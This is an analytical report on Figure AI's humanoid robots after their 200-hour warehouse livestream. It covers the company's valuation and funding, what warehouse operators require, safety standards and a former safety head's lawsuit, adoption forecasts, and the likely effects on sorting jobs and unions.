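Figure (2025) announced in September 2025 that investors had committed more than $1 billion to its Series C funding round, at a valuation of $39 billion. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, and the other investors included Brookfield, Nvidia, Intel Capital, Salesforce and Qualcomm Ventures.

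The $39 billion valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new investment. Investors paid $1 billion for about 2.6% of the company, and the valuation comes from applying their price per share to all the shares, not from an offer for the whole company. Investors in such rounds often get their money back before other shareholders if the company does badly, which makes their shares worth more than ordinary ones. The price was set eight months before the 200-hour livestream, so it doesn't reflect investors' reaction to it.

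Sacra's estimate of Figure's rental fee, about $1,000 per robot per month, shows how far the valuation is ahead of any likely revenue. If customers rented all 1,000 Figure 03s at that price, the company would earn $12 million a year. Suppose that a mature robot company is worth ten times its annual revenue. Figure would then need $3.9 billion a year to justify its price:

- at $1,000 per month, 325,000 rented robots
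- at Agility's $8,500 per month, about 38,000

At its full planned capacity, BotQ's first line would take 27 years to build the larger number of robots and just over three years to build the smaller. The smaller number assumes a fee more than twice what a parcel hub could afford under the cost assumptions used earlier for the livestream, in which three robots shared a belt. Investors who bought in at a $39 billion valuation must therefore expect better-paid work than sorting parcels, much larger factories, or both.

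Figure has plenty of cash for now. Adcock put it at more than $1 billion in May 2026, and Koetsier reported more than $2 billion in November, but gave no source for that total. The increase is puzzling because Gonzales (2026), in *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push*, reported that Figure had raised nearly $2 billion in its entire history by early September. Figure had already spent part of that on four years of engineering, so the November total must include other money, unless it counts sums that investors have promised but not yet paid. The extra money could have come from loans, an unannounced funding round, or Nscale, which agreed in September to invest an undisclosed amount.

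The $3.5 billion agreement with Nscale is mainly a commitment to spend. It runs for several years, and the two companies intend to expand it beyond $6 billion. The capacity could eventually reach 100,000 Nvidia processors, with the first of them in Barstow, Texas. Figure doesn't have to pay everything at once, but the companies haven't published a payment schedule. If the initial commitment were spread evenly over five years, for example, it would cost $700 million a year, more than four times Agility's total annual spending at its early-2026 rate. Figure's $2 billion would cover less than three years of that, even if the company spent nothing on robots or staff.

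Some of the money invested in Figure will also return to its investors. Nscale is investing in Figure, which will use the money to pay Nscale as a customer, and Nvidia, another investor, makes the processors that Nscale will rent out. Such arrangements are legitimate and can give a young company what it needs sooner. But like Agility's warrants, they make it harder to tell whether outsiders with nothing else to gain think the robots are worth buying.

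### The case for the valuation, and the doubts

Jesse Coors-Blankenship gave the most useful investor's reading of the livestream, interpreting it as a test of reliability. Humanoid Guide describes him as an investor but does not say whether he holds shares in Figure. Fernando Varela and Marc Benioff, who have also promoted Figure's robots, both have a stake in the company, Benioff through Salesforce.

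Optimists see the demonstration as the proof of reliability that humanoids had lacked. People had seen them dance, fold towels and pick up parts, but hardly anyone had watched one do a dull job for days. A robot that rarely stops also needs few attendants, which keeps its cost down. Optimists regard the thousand robots on campus as stock to be placed under future contracts, and the Catalyst agreement as the first of many.

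Agility's accounts are the best evidence against this. If customers were waiting only for reliable work, then after two years of Digit working at GXO, Agility should have brought in more than $174,000 in half a year. Optimists can reasonably answer that Digit only moves totes inside a separated work cell, and that customers are waiting for robots that can do more. But that would mean customers want robots that are safe and versatile as well as reliable, and the livestream didn't test safety around people or a second job.

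Scott Stevens, the founder of the investment firm Grays Peak Capital, is doubtful about the whole sector. In ION Analytics' *Agility Robotics tests public desire for humanoids at a discount*, he said that companies often overstate their orders, since most customers can cancel at any time, and that he would give little weight to orders for a robot still in development. He may have an interest in that view, because he deals with companies that sell other kinds of automation, some with $300 million to $1 billion in sales, and thinks humanoids draw attention away from them. Still, he rated Figure slightly ahead of Agility in deployments, technology and capital. His rating on deployments seems to conflict with the public record, because Agility has more customers with robots at work and has published the terms of its largest order.

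Agility's backers are naturally more hopeful. Michael Klein, who ran the SPAC, called Agility a "humanoid first mover with proven technology" in the announcement carried by I-Connect007. Nicolas Sauvage's TDK Ventures has held a stake since 2020, but he suggested tests that Agility could fail: more robots at existing customers, more kinds of work at each site, better use of every robot and a measurable return for the customer. By those tests, Figure's second project at BMW counts modestly in its favor. Figure's 200 hours in its own building hardly count, except as a hint of what uptime might be elsewhere.

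A price far ahead of contracts can be rational. Suppose an investor believes that Figure would be worth $400 billion if humanoids became common and nothing if they didn't. Ignoring the years of waiting, $39 billion is a fair price if the chance of success is about 10%. Each additional percentage point adds $4 billion, so a demonstration that made success slightly more likely could justify a large change in price while leaving failure by far the most likely outcome. A warehouse manager who needs parcels sorted tonight can't spread that risk over many companies, as an investor can, and shouldn't treat Figure's valuation as a sign that its robots are ready.

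Doubters can also point to Figure's claim of a "fleet" at BMW, which Fortune questioned. Agility now has to publish its revenue every quarter, so investors will soon see whether its order produces rental income. Figure doesn't have to do this, but it could let an accounting firm confirm how many robots customers are paying for and how much they pay, without revealing anything about how Helix works.

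## What warehouse operators require before they buy

GXO, DHL, UPS and Amazon don't seem to have commented publicly on Figure's May 2026 livestream. Catalyst Brands, the only warehouse customer Figure has named, doesn't seem to have either, and Figure quoted nobody from Catalyst when it announced their agreement. This silence is weak evidence either way, because large companies rarely review a supplier's demonstration in public, and GXO works with several of Figure's competitors. But GXO and DHL have said a good deal about what they want from robots.

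### What operators say they want

GXO expected to have about 20,000 robots in its warehouses in 2026. "In production, zero will be humanoids this year," Patrick Kelleher, its chief executive, told analysts on 5 August, eleven weeks after the livestream ended (transcript, GXO 2026). He thought humanoids were probably two years away from production use.

Kelleher also told investors that GXO's operating profit is only 3.5% to 4% of its revenue, which helps explain the caution. At that margin, robots that raised a site's costs by about 4% would wipe out its profit. The company can afford dozens of small pilots, but not hundreds of robots that cost slightly more than the people they replace.

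Brady (2026) reported in *GXO CEO* that Kelleher's ideal humanoid is strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick. Kelleher showed little interest in the robot that had just beaten Usain Bolt's 100-metre record in Beijing, and more in a robot hand that could spread its fingers. Brady wrote that some of the humanoids in GXO's operations can already do the work Kelleher described, but gave no speeds or error rates. Figure's livestream tested only small packages, a task closer to sorting lipstick than to unloading a truck.

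DHL already unloads boxes from trailers with a specialized machine, a wheeled, one-armed robot called Stretch from Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas. DHL reports rates of up to 700 cases an hour. That is just over half the pace of Figure's robots, but boxes in a trailer are usually bigger and heavier, and Stretch reached its rate at DHL's own sites. DHL's next priority is case picking, or collecting whole boxes from storage to fill orders. This is the most labor-intensive activity in its warehouse division, so a humanoid that did it well would probably interest DHL more than one that turned parcels over.

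UPS and Amazon have made less of their requirements public. Fortune cited unnamed sources when it reported talks between UPS and Figure, and said it was unclear which tasks the robots would do. Agility says it expects to work with Amazon again after releasing its own next robot. That would suggest Amazon wants something the current Digit can't do, but this is the supplier's account.

### From a trial to a purchase

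A supplier has to pass several stages before GXO buys anything. Adrian Stoch, then its chief automation officer, described them in Automated Warehouse's *GXO tests Dexterity robots and AI for depalletizing, labeling, and repalletizing* and said that "very few get through the funnel". GXO picks candidates, talks to the vendors and works out whether there is a business case before it runs a trial to find out whether the machine works and how fast it picks.

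Figure's livestream could help persuade warehouse operators to consider its robots. It would do less to justify buying them, because that decision also depends on costs and error rates that Figure hasn't published.

GXO's agreement with Apptronik shows what the later stages involve. From 2027 the two companies will test the humanoid Apollo in working warehouses on picking, packing, sorting and moving cases and totes. They will judge each use separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, according to Robotics & Automation News. The plan for up to 1,000 robots depends on meeting those targets, which the companies haven't published.

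Apollo has reached 96% of the human baseline in tests of tasks such as kitting (gathering items into a set), according to 蕃新聞's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Figure's robots reached 98.5% of the intern's output in their ten-hour contest. Neither result comes with an error rate, and the Apollo report doesn't explain how the baseline was measured.

A robot that is slower than a person can still be worth renting. Koetsier (2026) wrote in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids With Plan For Up To 1,000 Apptronik* that GXO will pay for Apollo much as it pays for human labor. A robot with 96% of a person's output saves money if its full hourly cost, including attendants and errors, is less than 96% of a worker's.

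### The conditions, and what the livestream showed

Soon after the livestream began, Jungco wrote that buyers would want to see the performance repeated in real warehouses or factories, with data on safety, uptime and cost. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving the Demo Stage. Now Comes the Hard Part* adds throughput, error rate, integration cost and whether the robot fits into existing work without redesigning the building. A buyer could turn these into conditions like those in the table.

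| Condition | What the buyer needs to know | What the livestream showed |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput at a stated error rate | Readable labels per hour, on the buyer's own packages | About 1,250 placements an hour, with no error rate |
| Uptime over months | Share of scheduled hours worked | No reported stoppage in 200 hours, with spare robots |
| Interventions per hour | Every human action, however small | No count |
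| Damaged or odd packages | Share handled, and what happens to the rest | Little, because the stock was fixed |
| Links to warehouse software | Whether the robot responds to the hub's systems | Nothing |
| Repair time | Hours from a fault to normal work | Nothing |
| Safety near people | How the robot stops, and how much space it needs | Nothing |

The livestream met about half of each of the first two conditions. It ran for 200 hours, little more than a quarter of a month of continuous work.

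A count of interventions should include small jobs that don't stop the belt. If the blogger Pain was right that about one package in a hundred went over the side, a station would drop 12 an hour. At 30 seconds each, fetching them would take an attendant six minutes an hour per station. A customer with ten stations would need a full-time employee to pick up packages, even if Figure reported no failures.

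Repair time can matter as much as the number of faults:

uptime = time between faults ÷ (time between faults + repair time)

The livestream does not rule out stoppages as frequent as one every 67 hours. At that rate, uptime would be 98.5% if each repair took an hour, 89% if it took eight hours and only 48% if the customer had to wait three days for a technician. Spare robots can cover for those under repair only while enough spares are working. A buyer therefore needs a promised repair time in the contract, and probably a stock of spare parts nearby.

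A working hub also has to handle exceptions, which the roboticist Ayanna Howard noted were missing from Figure's task. If 2% of packages were torn, leaking, too heavy or missing a label, a station working at the livestream's pace would receive 25 of them an hour. The robot would have to recognise them and put them somewhere safe, though it wouldn't have to fix them.

The robot also has to exchange information with the hub's other machines, for example to pause when the sorter is full. DHL (2026) uses SVT Robotics' SOFTBOT platform to connect different makers' robots to its warehouse systems and monitor them across sites on one dashboard. If Figure could connect its robots to such a platform, DHL could compare them directly with its existing machines.

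Training a robot may become the easier part of setting it up. A GXO manager told Logistics Matters that the robots in the company's current pilots need almost no programming because they learn by watching and copying employees. But warehouses still have to connect the robots, test them and make them safe.

A buyer could check most of the conditions in one trial by running the robots for a month on its own packages, using the hub's scanner to count readable labels, and logging every time someone touched a robot or a fallen package. GXO can afford to run many such trials, but a smaller warehouse can't and will depend on what GXO and DHL choose to publish.

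### Why cutting the power is not enough

Most industrial machines protect people by stopping when someone opens a gate or crosses a light beam. The controls stop the motors, and brakes hold the joints in place. A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the controls cut the power.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. A robot can stop working and remain standing under power, but then people's safety depends on the same motors, sensors and software that may have just failed. It can also sit or kneel before the power goes off, but this takes time and floor space, and a robot that is holding a heavy box or has a damaged leg may not manage it.

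A falling humanoid can do serious harm. If Figure 03, which is about 1.73 metres tall, toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.73) = 7.1 metres per second

or about 26 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone beneath it.

The need to stop safely also affects how much space the robot takes up. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second. If a humanoid needs two seconds to sit down, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time. Adding the robot's height, in case it falls towards the person, gives

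1.6 × 2 + 1.73 = 4.9 metres

The sensors would have to detect the person at least that far away, and farther if the robot was walking. A fixed arm that stops in half a second needs only 0.8 metres beyond its reach. A crowded parcel hub may not have five clear metres around every sorting station. If the robot stopped whenever someone came within that distance, its uptime would fall.

### The safety rules and the missing standard

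The usual safety standards don't fit a robot that can lose its balance. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional society, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands securely by itself. A proposal for a new standard, on the website of the British standards body BSI, explains where the existing ones fall short:

- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of a robot moving around.
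- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and excludes robots that balance actively.
- ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings.

Employers in the United States have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. Without a suitable safety standard, a warehouse operator and its robot supplier have to work out for themselves what is safe enough, and the operator takes much of the blame if they are wrong.

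The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers machines with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which experts review before a wider vote. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Novanta supplies parts to robot makers and belongs to the working group, so it knows the schedule but also has an interest in the result.

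Even then, the standard won't cover everything operators want. It deals with the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on installing robots for particular jobs. It also doesn't address the hazards of freezers, although Kelleher told Brady that GXO was working on humanoids for freezers at minus 32 degrees.

European standards bodies also plan to adopt the document. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), lists it under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally cites the finished standard, makers that follow it can presume their robots meet the legal requirements it covers, which would make approval much simpler than arguing each case from general principles.

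Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids. The article says China certifies the robot's intelligence, while North America certifies the workspace. Under the North American approach, changing a robot's job may take more than a change of software, which weakens one argument for humanoids. A robot that sorts parcels by day and unloads trailers by night has two workspaces, and a safety assessment for the sorting belt is of little use for the trailer.

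### How makers protect people meanwhile

Agility relies on separated work cells until Digit 5 arrives. GXO expects to start with Digit 4 at two new sites in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). The sites will probably need separated cells at first, so GXO may have to pay for barriers that it later removes.

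Figure's system of swapping robots makes it harder to separate them from people. A fence would have to enclose the chargers and the path to them as well as the belt. If a robot broke down inside, a technician would have to enter, and the other robots might have to stop, in which case the spares could not keep the belt running.

Sensors can replace some of the fencing. Warehouse Automation's *GXO conducting early-stage humanoid feasibility study* says Apptronik's Apollo can work directly with people because it has a flexible safety zone and controls that limit the force it uses. But the article dates from an early stage of the project and gives no test results.

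Figure 03 has soft outer parts, which Automotive Logistics reports are meant to improve safety. Padding spreads the force of a blow and prevents some cuts and pinches, but it doesn't stop a 61-kilogram robot from falling on someone. A robot half as heavy would fall from the same height with half the energy, though it might lift less.

A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the balance problem. GXO is testing wheeled humanoids alongside walking ones to find out whether the walking ones do enough extra work to justify the space and safety measures they need.

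### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

Robert Gruendel sued Figure in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could* that these concerns included the warning about skull fractures.

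Newsio (2025) reported that Figure did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Figure attributes Gruendel's dismissal to his performance. No ruling or settlement seems to be public as of early December 2026, so Gruendel's claims remain allegations.

A ruling might not settle whether the robots are safe. A court could find that Figure fired Gruendel for raising concerns without deciding whether he was right, or that Figure had good grounds to dismiss him even though some of his warnings were correct. Some of his warnings may concern the older Figure 02, since Figure unveiled its successor only weeks before he sued.

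The case still gives buyers a reason to ask Figure for its risk assessment, its records of falls and collisions, and an outside engineer's tests of how hard the robot can strike. Figure could supply these without waiting for the court or for ISO.

### Forecasts of adoption

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to companies, published its forecast in January, four months before the livestream. It predicted that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 would put them into production in supply chains and manufacturing. Most of those robots would work in tightly controlled places. The press release describes no survey sample or method, so the numbers are best read as the analysts' judgment.

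Gartner said that humanoids lacked the dexterity and adaptability for jobs such as picking mixed goods, unloading trailers and handling exceptions, and that they were hard to connect to existing systems. It also said that they cost several times as much as robots designed for a particular set of tasks, with lower throughput and uptime, and that their batteries ran out too soon. It expected most companies to do better with "polyfunctional" robots, such as a wheeled machine with a telescopic arm that can move boxes and scan stock.

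The livestream weakened the objection about batteries, because Figure kept one workstation going for 200 hours by rotating its robots. The robots also handled mixed packages faster than Gartner's description suggests. Sacra's estimated rental fee of $1,000 a month would weaken the objection about cost if Figure confirmed it and could make money at that price. The livestream did not address trailers, exceptions or connections to warehouse software.

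Whether Gartner is right will depend partly on what counts as production. GXO, Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian plants, Longcheer, Joyson and the logistics centre that uses Robot Era's machines all have humanoids doing or starting real work. If all six count, 14 more companies by the end of 2028 would prove the forecast wrong. But GXO doesn't count Digit's work as production, and by its standard some of the others might not count either.

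Gartner also counted companies, not robots. Twenty customers with 350 robots each could fulfill Agility's forecast of 7,000 Digit 5s by 2030, which sounds far more optimistic than Gartner's. Each customer would need only about a third as many robots as GXO might rent from Apptronik. Humanoids could therefore become common in the warehouses of a few very large customers while most operators have none.

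Morgan Stanley, whose clients are mainly investors, said in May 2025 that adoption was "likely to accelerate in the 2030s" and that the market could top $5 trillion by 2050, Newsio reported. This is compatible with slow adoption until 2028. Gartner's forecast conflicts more directly with the view of executives at AgiBot, which sells robots, that 2026 is the first year of real deployment.

Kelleher's estimate falls between these views. If GXO puts humanoids into production two years after the August call, in about August 2028, it will be just in time to be among the fewer than 20 companies in Gartner's forecast. For now, Gartner recommends humanoids only to companies with a high appetite for risk, and advises them to start with pilots aimed at particular bottlenecks. GXO fits that description, but a warehouse with a single sorting belt probably doesn't, and could wait for the results of GXO's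 2027 trials before renting any humanoids.

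## What the demonstration says about warehouse jobs

### How people read the livestream

*Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Financial News, compared Figure's belt with the logistics centres of the online retailer Coupang and said the video had effectively proved the robot could work like a human. It quoted one viewer's comment, "Guys, we're cooked." Viewers quoted by The Asia Business Daily expected part-time warehouse work to disappear, and one thought a logistics centre would soon need only one person. Others answered that human hands were still better.

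The single-person prediction goes far beyond what the robots did. They put packages on a belt, while a logistics centre also needs people to unload trailers, clear jams, deal with torn parcels and load vans. But the viewer who expected to lose their job "in a few years" could still be right if that job is mostly feeding a belt.

A more hopeful reading is that robots will take jobs people don't want. The CyberGuy column on Fox News suggested that companies might use them for repetitive work that is physically demanding or hard to staff, though it also called the worries about jobs real. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Del Rey in 2024 that Digit takes on tasks that people don't want or that an ageing workforce can't or shouldn't do. In the same article, Brett Adcock predicted a world in which "any physical labor is a choice". That would be true only for people with some other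 income. A job can also be hard to fill because it pays too little for such tiring work, and the employer could then raise the pay.

Other people saw the demonstration mainly as a show. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar joked that the robots were "stealing jobs from warehouse workers AND streamers". The roboticist Ayanna Howard made the more serious criticism that the robots were doing very little of a sorter's job. The stream worked as publicity, drawing more than 3 million views in its first 24 hours by Humanoid Guide's count. The robots' endurance was real, but the prospect of publicity gave Figure a reason to choose a task they could keep doing.

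The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on the livestream, *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses*, records public concern about jobs but no harm. The monitor therefore classes the event as a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, in which harm has occurred. The entry is weak evidence about employment because an AI system wrote the summary and classification from press coverage, and it placed the robots in a warehouse when they were at Figure's headquarters.

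### How many sorters the robots could replace

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about three million hand laborers and movers of freight and stock in 2024, at a median wage of roughly $18 an hour. Only some of them sort parcels. The work is fairly dangerous. In 2023 employers in transport and warehousing recorded about 4.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.4 across private industry. Many people also leave quickly. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, New York Times, 2021) reported that Amazon's hourly workforce had a turnover of about 150% a year.

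Figure's robots placed 249,560 packages in 200 hours. At the average pace of Aimé Gérard, the intern who competed against them, one person would have needed 193 paid hours, or just under five 40-hour weeks. A workstation that kept this up all year would do the work of about four people:

8,760 hours × 1,248 ÷ 1,292 = 8,460 hours of human work

8,460 ÷ 2,000 hours per full-time worker = 4.2 workers

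Three robots shared the workstation, so each one would replace about 1.4 full-time sorters. New jobs for attendants would offset some of those losses. The table applies the calculation to the 1,000 Figure 03s built by November 2026, to a year's output at the planned capacity of Figure's first production line, and to the company's four-year goal.

| Robots | Sorters' jobs replaced | Net loss, one attendant per ten stations | Net loss, one attendant per two stations |
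|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 12,000 | 16,900 | 15,200 | 8,200 |
| 100,000 | 141,000 | 126,000 | 68,000 |

Even if every Figure 03 built so far sorted parcels day and night, they would replace only about one in 2,100 of the three million workers. All 100,000 robots would replace nearly 5%. Both estimates are high for the number of robots, because few hubs have enough parcels to keep every belt busy around the clock, and Figure also wants to send robots to factories and homes.

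The losses could still be severe in particular places. If most of the 100,000 robots went to parcel hubs, the job losses would fall on a much smaller group than three million people, often in towns where a hub is one of the main employers. The calculation also assumes that robots work at Gérard's pace on real freight. A robot half as productive would replace half as many people, and few operators would rent it.

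### Why UPS is cutting jobs

UPS announced on 27 January 2026 that it would cut up to 30,000 jobs that year and close 24 buildings. CTV News reported that the company was reducing its deliveries for Amazon, its largest customer, by another million parcels a day. About 60% of the Amazon business was losing money, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*, and UPS expected the smaller network to save $3 billion.

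The cuts cover drivers as well as package handlers. According to PortCalls' *UPS to slash 30,000 jobs, shut down 24 facilities in 2026*, chief financial officer Brian Dykes said UPS planned no layoffs and would rely on attrition and on buyouts for full-time drivers. The company had already eliminated 48,000 jobs and closed 93 buildings in 2025.

No published evidence connects humanoids with either round of cuts. UPS announced the 2026 cuts more than three months before the livestream, and it has not confirmed buying any robots from Figure. The blogger Mike Kalil mentioned the 30,000 jobs in the same post as investors' claims of a huge UPS order, which could lead readers to connect the two, but he offered no evidence that they are linked.

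The size of the cuts also makes a link implausible. UPS planned to eliminate about 25 million operating hours in 2026. At the livestream's pace, replacing that many hours of human work would take

25 million ÷ 8,460 = about 2,950 workstations, or 8,900 robots

That is nearly nine times as many Figure 03s as Figure had built by November. Many of the hours UPS is cutting are drivers' hours, and the robots can't do drivers' work.

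Putting parcels on a belt is a small part of the work UPS pays people to do. At Gérard's pace, putting a million parcels on a belt once takes about 770 hours, or 97 eight-hour shifts. If each parcel passed through three hubs, UPS would need about 290 shifts a day for that task. Even a perfect sorting robot would affect only a fraction of the jobs connected with those parcels.

Other kinds of automation did play a part in UPS's plans. When UPS announced the 2025 cuts, its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that more automation would "lessen our dependency on labor", according to Fortune. TechRepublic's *UPS Axes 30,000 Jobs as Amazon Era Comes to an End* reported that Dykes said in January 2026 that UPS would "further deploy automation". UPS was also spending $120 million on 400 truck-unloading robots from Pickle Robot, part of a $9 billion automation plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS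 Buys Hundreds of Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push* (2025). That is $300,000 per robot. UPS is evidently willing to pay a lot for machines that do one heavy job well, so sorters have more immediate reason to worry about specialised machines than about humanoids.

### Jobs that companies never fill

Amazon's plans show how automation can reduce employment without layoffs. The company's US workforce has more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million. According to estimates in internal documents obtained by the New York Times and quoted in CUNY Academic Commons' *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, automation would let Amazon avoid hiring over 160,000 people by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033, even though it expected to sell twice as many products by then.

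The documents put the saving at about 30 cents per item by 2027, across picking, packing and delivery. In the earlier cost comparison, the most favorable estimate for Figure's robots was a saving of less than one cent per package. Amazon must therefore be counting on changes to most of the work in its network, and a robot that only turned parcels label-down would contribute very little to the saving.

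Fortune (2025) also reported the opposite argument about Amazon's robots. More robots let a warehouse process more orders, which creates more exceptions for people to handle, and people must also manage and repair the robots. A heavily automated warehouse might then employ a thousand people or more. But the company as a whole could still employ fewer people than it otherwise would, because the busy warehouse would take over orders from other warehouses.

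High turnover makes this kind of reduction easy. If annual turnover is 150%, about 12% of workers leave each month, so an employer could shrink its staff by a tenth in under a month by not hiring replacements. Nobody would be dismissed, but people who would have applied for those jobs would have to look elsewhere.

Most legal protections don't cover people who were never hired. In August 2026 the Teamsters (2026), the union that represents UPS's drivers and package handlers and is trying to organise Amazon's, accused Amazon of breaking New York's law on advance notice of layoffs and asked the state to investigate. Advance notice can give employees time to find other work, but it can't help someone who never got the job. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, comes closer to covering such people. It would require large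 companies to report both layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI to the Department of Labor, though it would not restrict the use of robots.

Senator Bernie Sanders also wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about the Times report, saying that robotics and AI raise "fundamental questions about who will benefit". The letter, published by Senator Sanders's office (2025), cites Amazon's goal of automating 75% of its operations.

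### What the Teamsters can demand from UPS

The Teamsters don't seem to have commented on Figure's livestream, but they have opposed job cuts at UPS. In April 2025 the union's president, Sean O'Brien, said that UPS was contractually obliged to create 30,000 Teamsters jobs and would be "in for a hell of a fight" if it went after existing ones (Teamsters, 2025).

The union sued UPS in February 2026, arguing that its buyout offers to drivers broke the contract (Gruenberg, *Teamsters ‘Sue’ UPS ‘To Try To Halt Massive’ Job Cuts*, 2026). Under an April settlement, UPS may buy out no more than 7,500 drivers and can't offer another severance programme before the contract expires in 2028 (Bloomberg Law, *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement*, 2026). Buyouts can therefore account for at most a quarter of the 30,000 job cuts, and none of them go to sorters.

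The contract's clause on technological change would matter more to sorters. Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) defines such change broadly enough to include new equipment that reduces the number of workers in a job classification. The agreement lists drones and driverless vehicles but not humanoids, though a robot that replaced a sorter at a belt would almost certainly qualify.

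UPS would first have to give the union written details of the change and meet with it to discuss the effects. According to the union's summary, Teamsters (2023), the meeting must take place at least 45 days before the change. If the robots created new work that replaced or modified union members' work, UPS would have to give that work, including attending the robots, to union members and train them for it.

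The clause doesn't let the union keep robots out. In *Meeting New Threats at UPS*, Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the union, tells members they can monitor new technology and negotiate over its effects, but "can't stop it altogether". TDU expects automation to eliminate some inside sorting jobs permanently but not to affect delivery drivers' jobs. TDU has no reason to understate what the contract can do, so its account of the contract's limits is probably fair.

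The Teamsters' current contract runs until 31 July 2028, about when GXO's chief executive expects humanoids to be ready for production use. The union will know much more about what the robots can do when it negotiates the next contract, and could ask for stronger terms. Most American warehouse workers have no union to negotiate for them.

### Hyundai's union and Atlas

The union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea went further than the Teamsters. Hyundai plans to use Atlas in other factories after Georgia, and in January 2026 the union declared that no robot could enter the workplace without its agreement, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026).

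The union argued that three workers on 100 million won a year cost 300 million won, while a robot costs only maintenance once the company has bought it. Analysts put Atlas's price at about 200 million won ($130,000), so a robot that replaced all three would pay for itself in eight months. That assumes one robot can cover three shifts at a worker's pace. If Atlas needed three robots per position, as Figure did on the livestream, they would cost 600 million won, or two years of the workers' pay, before maintenance and attendants. Hyundai might still find that worthwhile.

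Jang Jaehoon, a vice chairman of Hyundai Motor Group, responded to such concerns by saying that the robots would do dangerous and repetitive jobs and create new kinds of work. The union, which wanted a guarantee, added employment and working conditions under AI to its demands in that year's wage talks, and in June more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to allow a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

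Partial strikes began at Hyundai Motor in July. Humanoid robots were clearly an issue, but not the only one. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) relays a report that this was the first time car industry workers had halted a plant over humanoids. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) attributes the strikes to disputes over bonuses, the retirement age and dismissed union members, and doesn't list robots among the causes. *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, includes protection against automation as one of three demands. The strikes alone don't show whether members would have given up pay to keep the robots out.

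The settlement in August gave the union much less than a veto:

- Hyundai will share its progress on new technology with the union, and the two sides will discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses.
- It will hire 500 production workers in South Korea, 200 of them in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.
- Both sides accept that robotics and AI in machines are unavoidable if the company is to survive.

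The 500 new jobs equal just over 1% of the union's membership. Depending on how many people retire, they may not keep the workforce at its present size. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote, according to The Korea Times' *Unionized workers at Hyundai Motor accept wage deal* (2026), after stoppages that had reduced the company's output by about 55,200 vehicles.

Lee (2026) reported in July, in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, that Hyundai and the union were also considering fixed monthly pay for production workers. Fixed pay would address a loss that job counts omit. A worker who keeps a job but loses overtime and night shifts to a robot could take home much less, and robots have their greatest advantage on night shifts.

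### What earlier robots did to jobs and wages

Economists were studying the effects of industrial robots before humanoids were sold as products. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas had more of the industries that were adopting robots, such as carmaking. To separate the effect of robots from local economic troubles, the paper predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42%, which is less than eight cents on a wage of $18 an hour. It also lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

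*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021) made a similar comparison for Germany from 1994 to 2014 but found no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs, but business services gained as many. Existing factory workers were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many changed occupation within the same workplace. The lost factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken. The same could happen in warehouses if companies reduce their staff through turnover, as UPS and Amazon plan to do.

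The 3.3 jobs per industrial robot can't be compared directly with the 1.4 sorters per Figure robot calculated above, because the 3.3 includes knock-on effects, such as shops losing business when factory workers lose their pay, while the 1.4 counts only the people at the belt. Industrial robots are also fast and strong, and one often does the work of several people, whereas three humanoids together did the work of about four.

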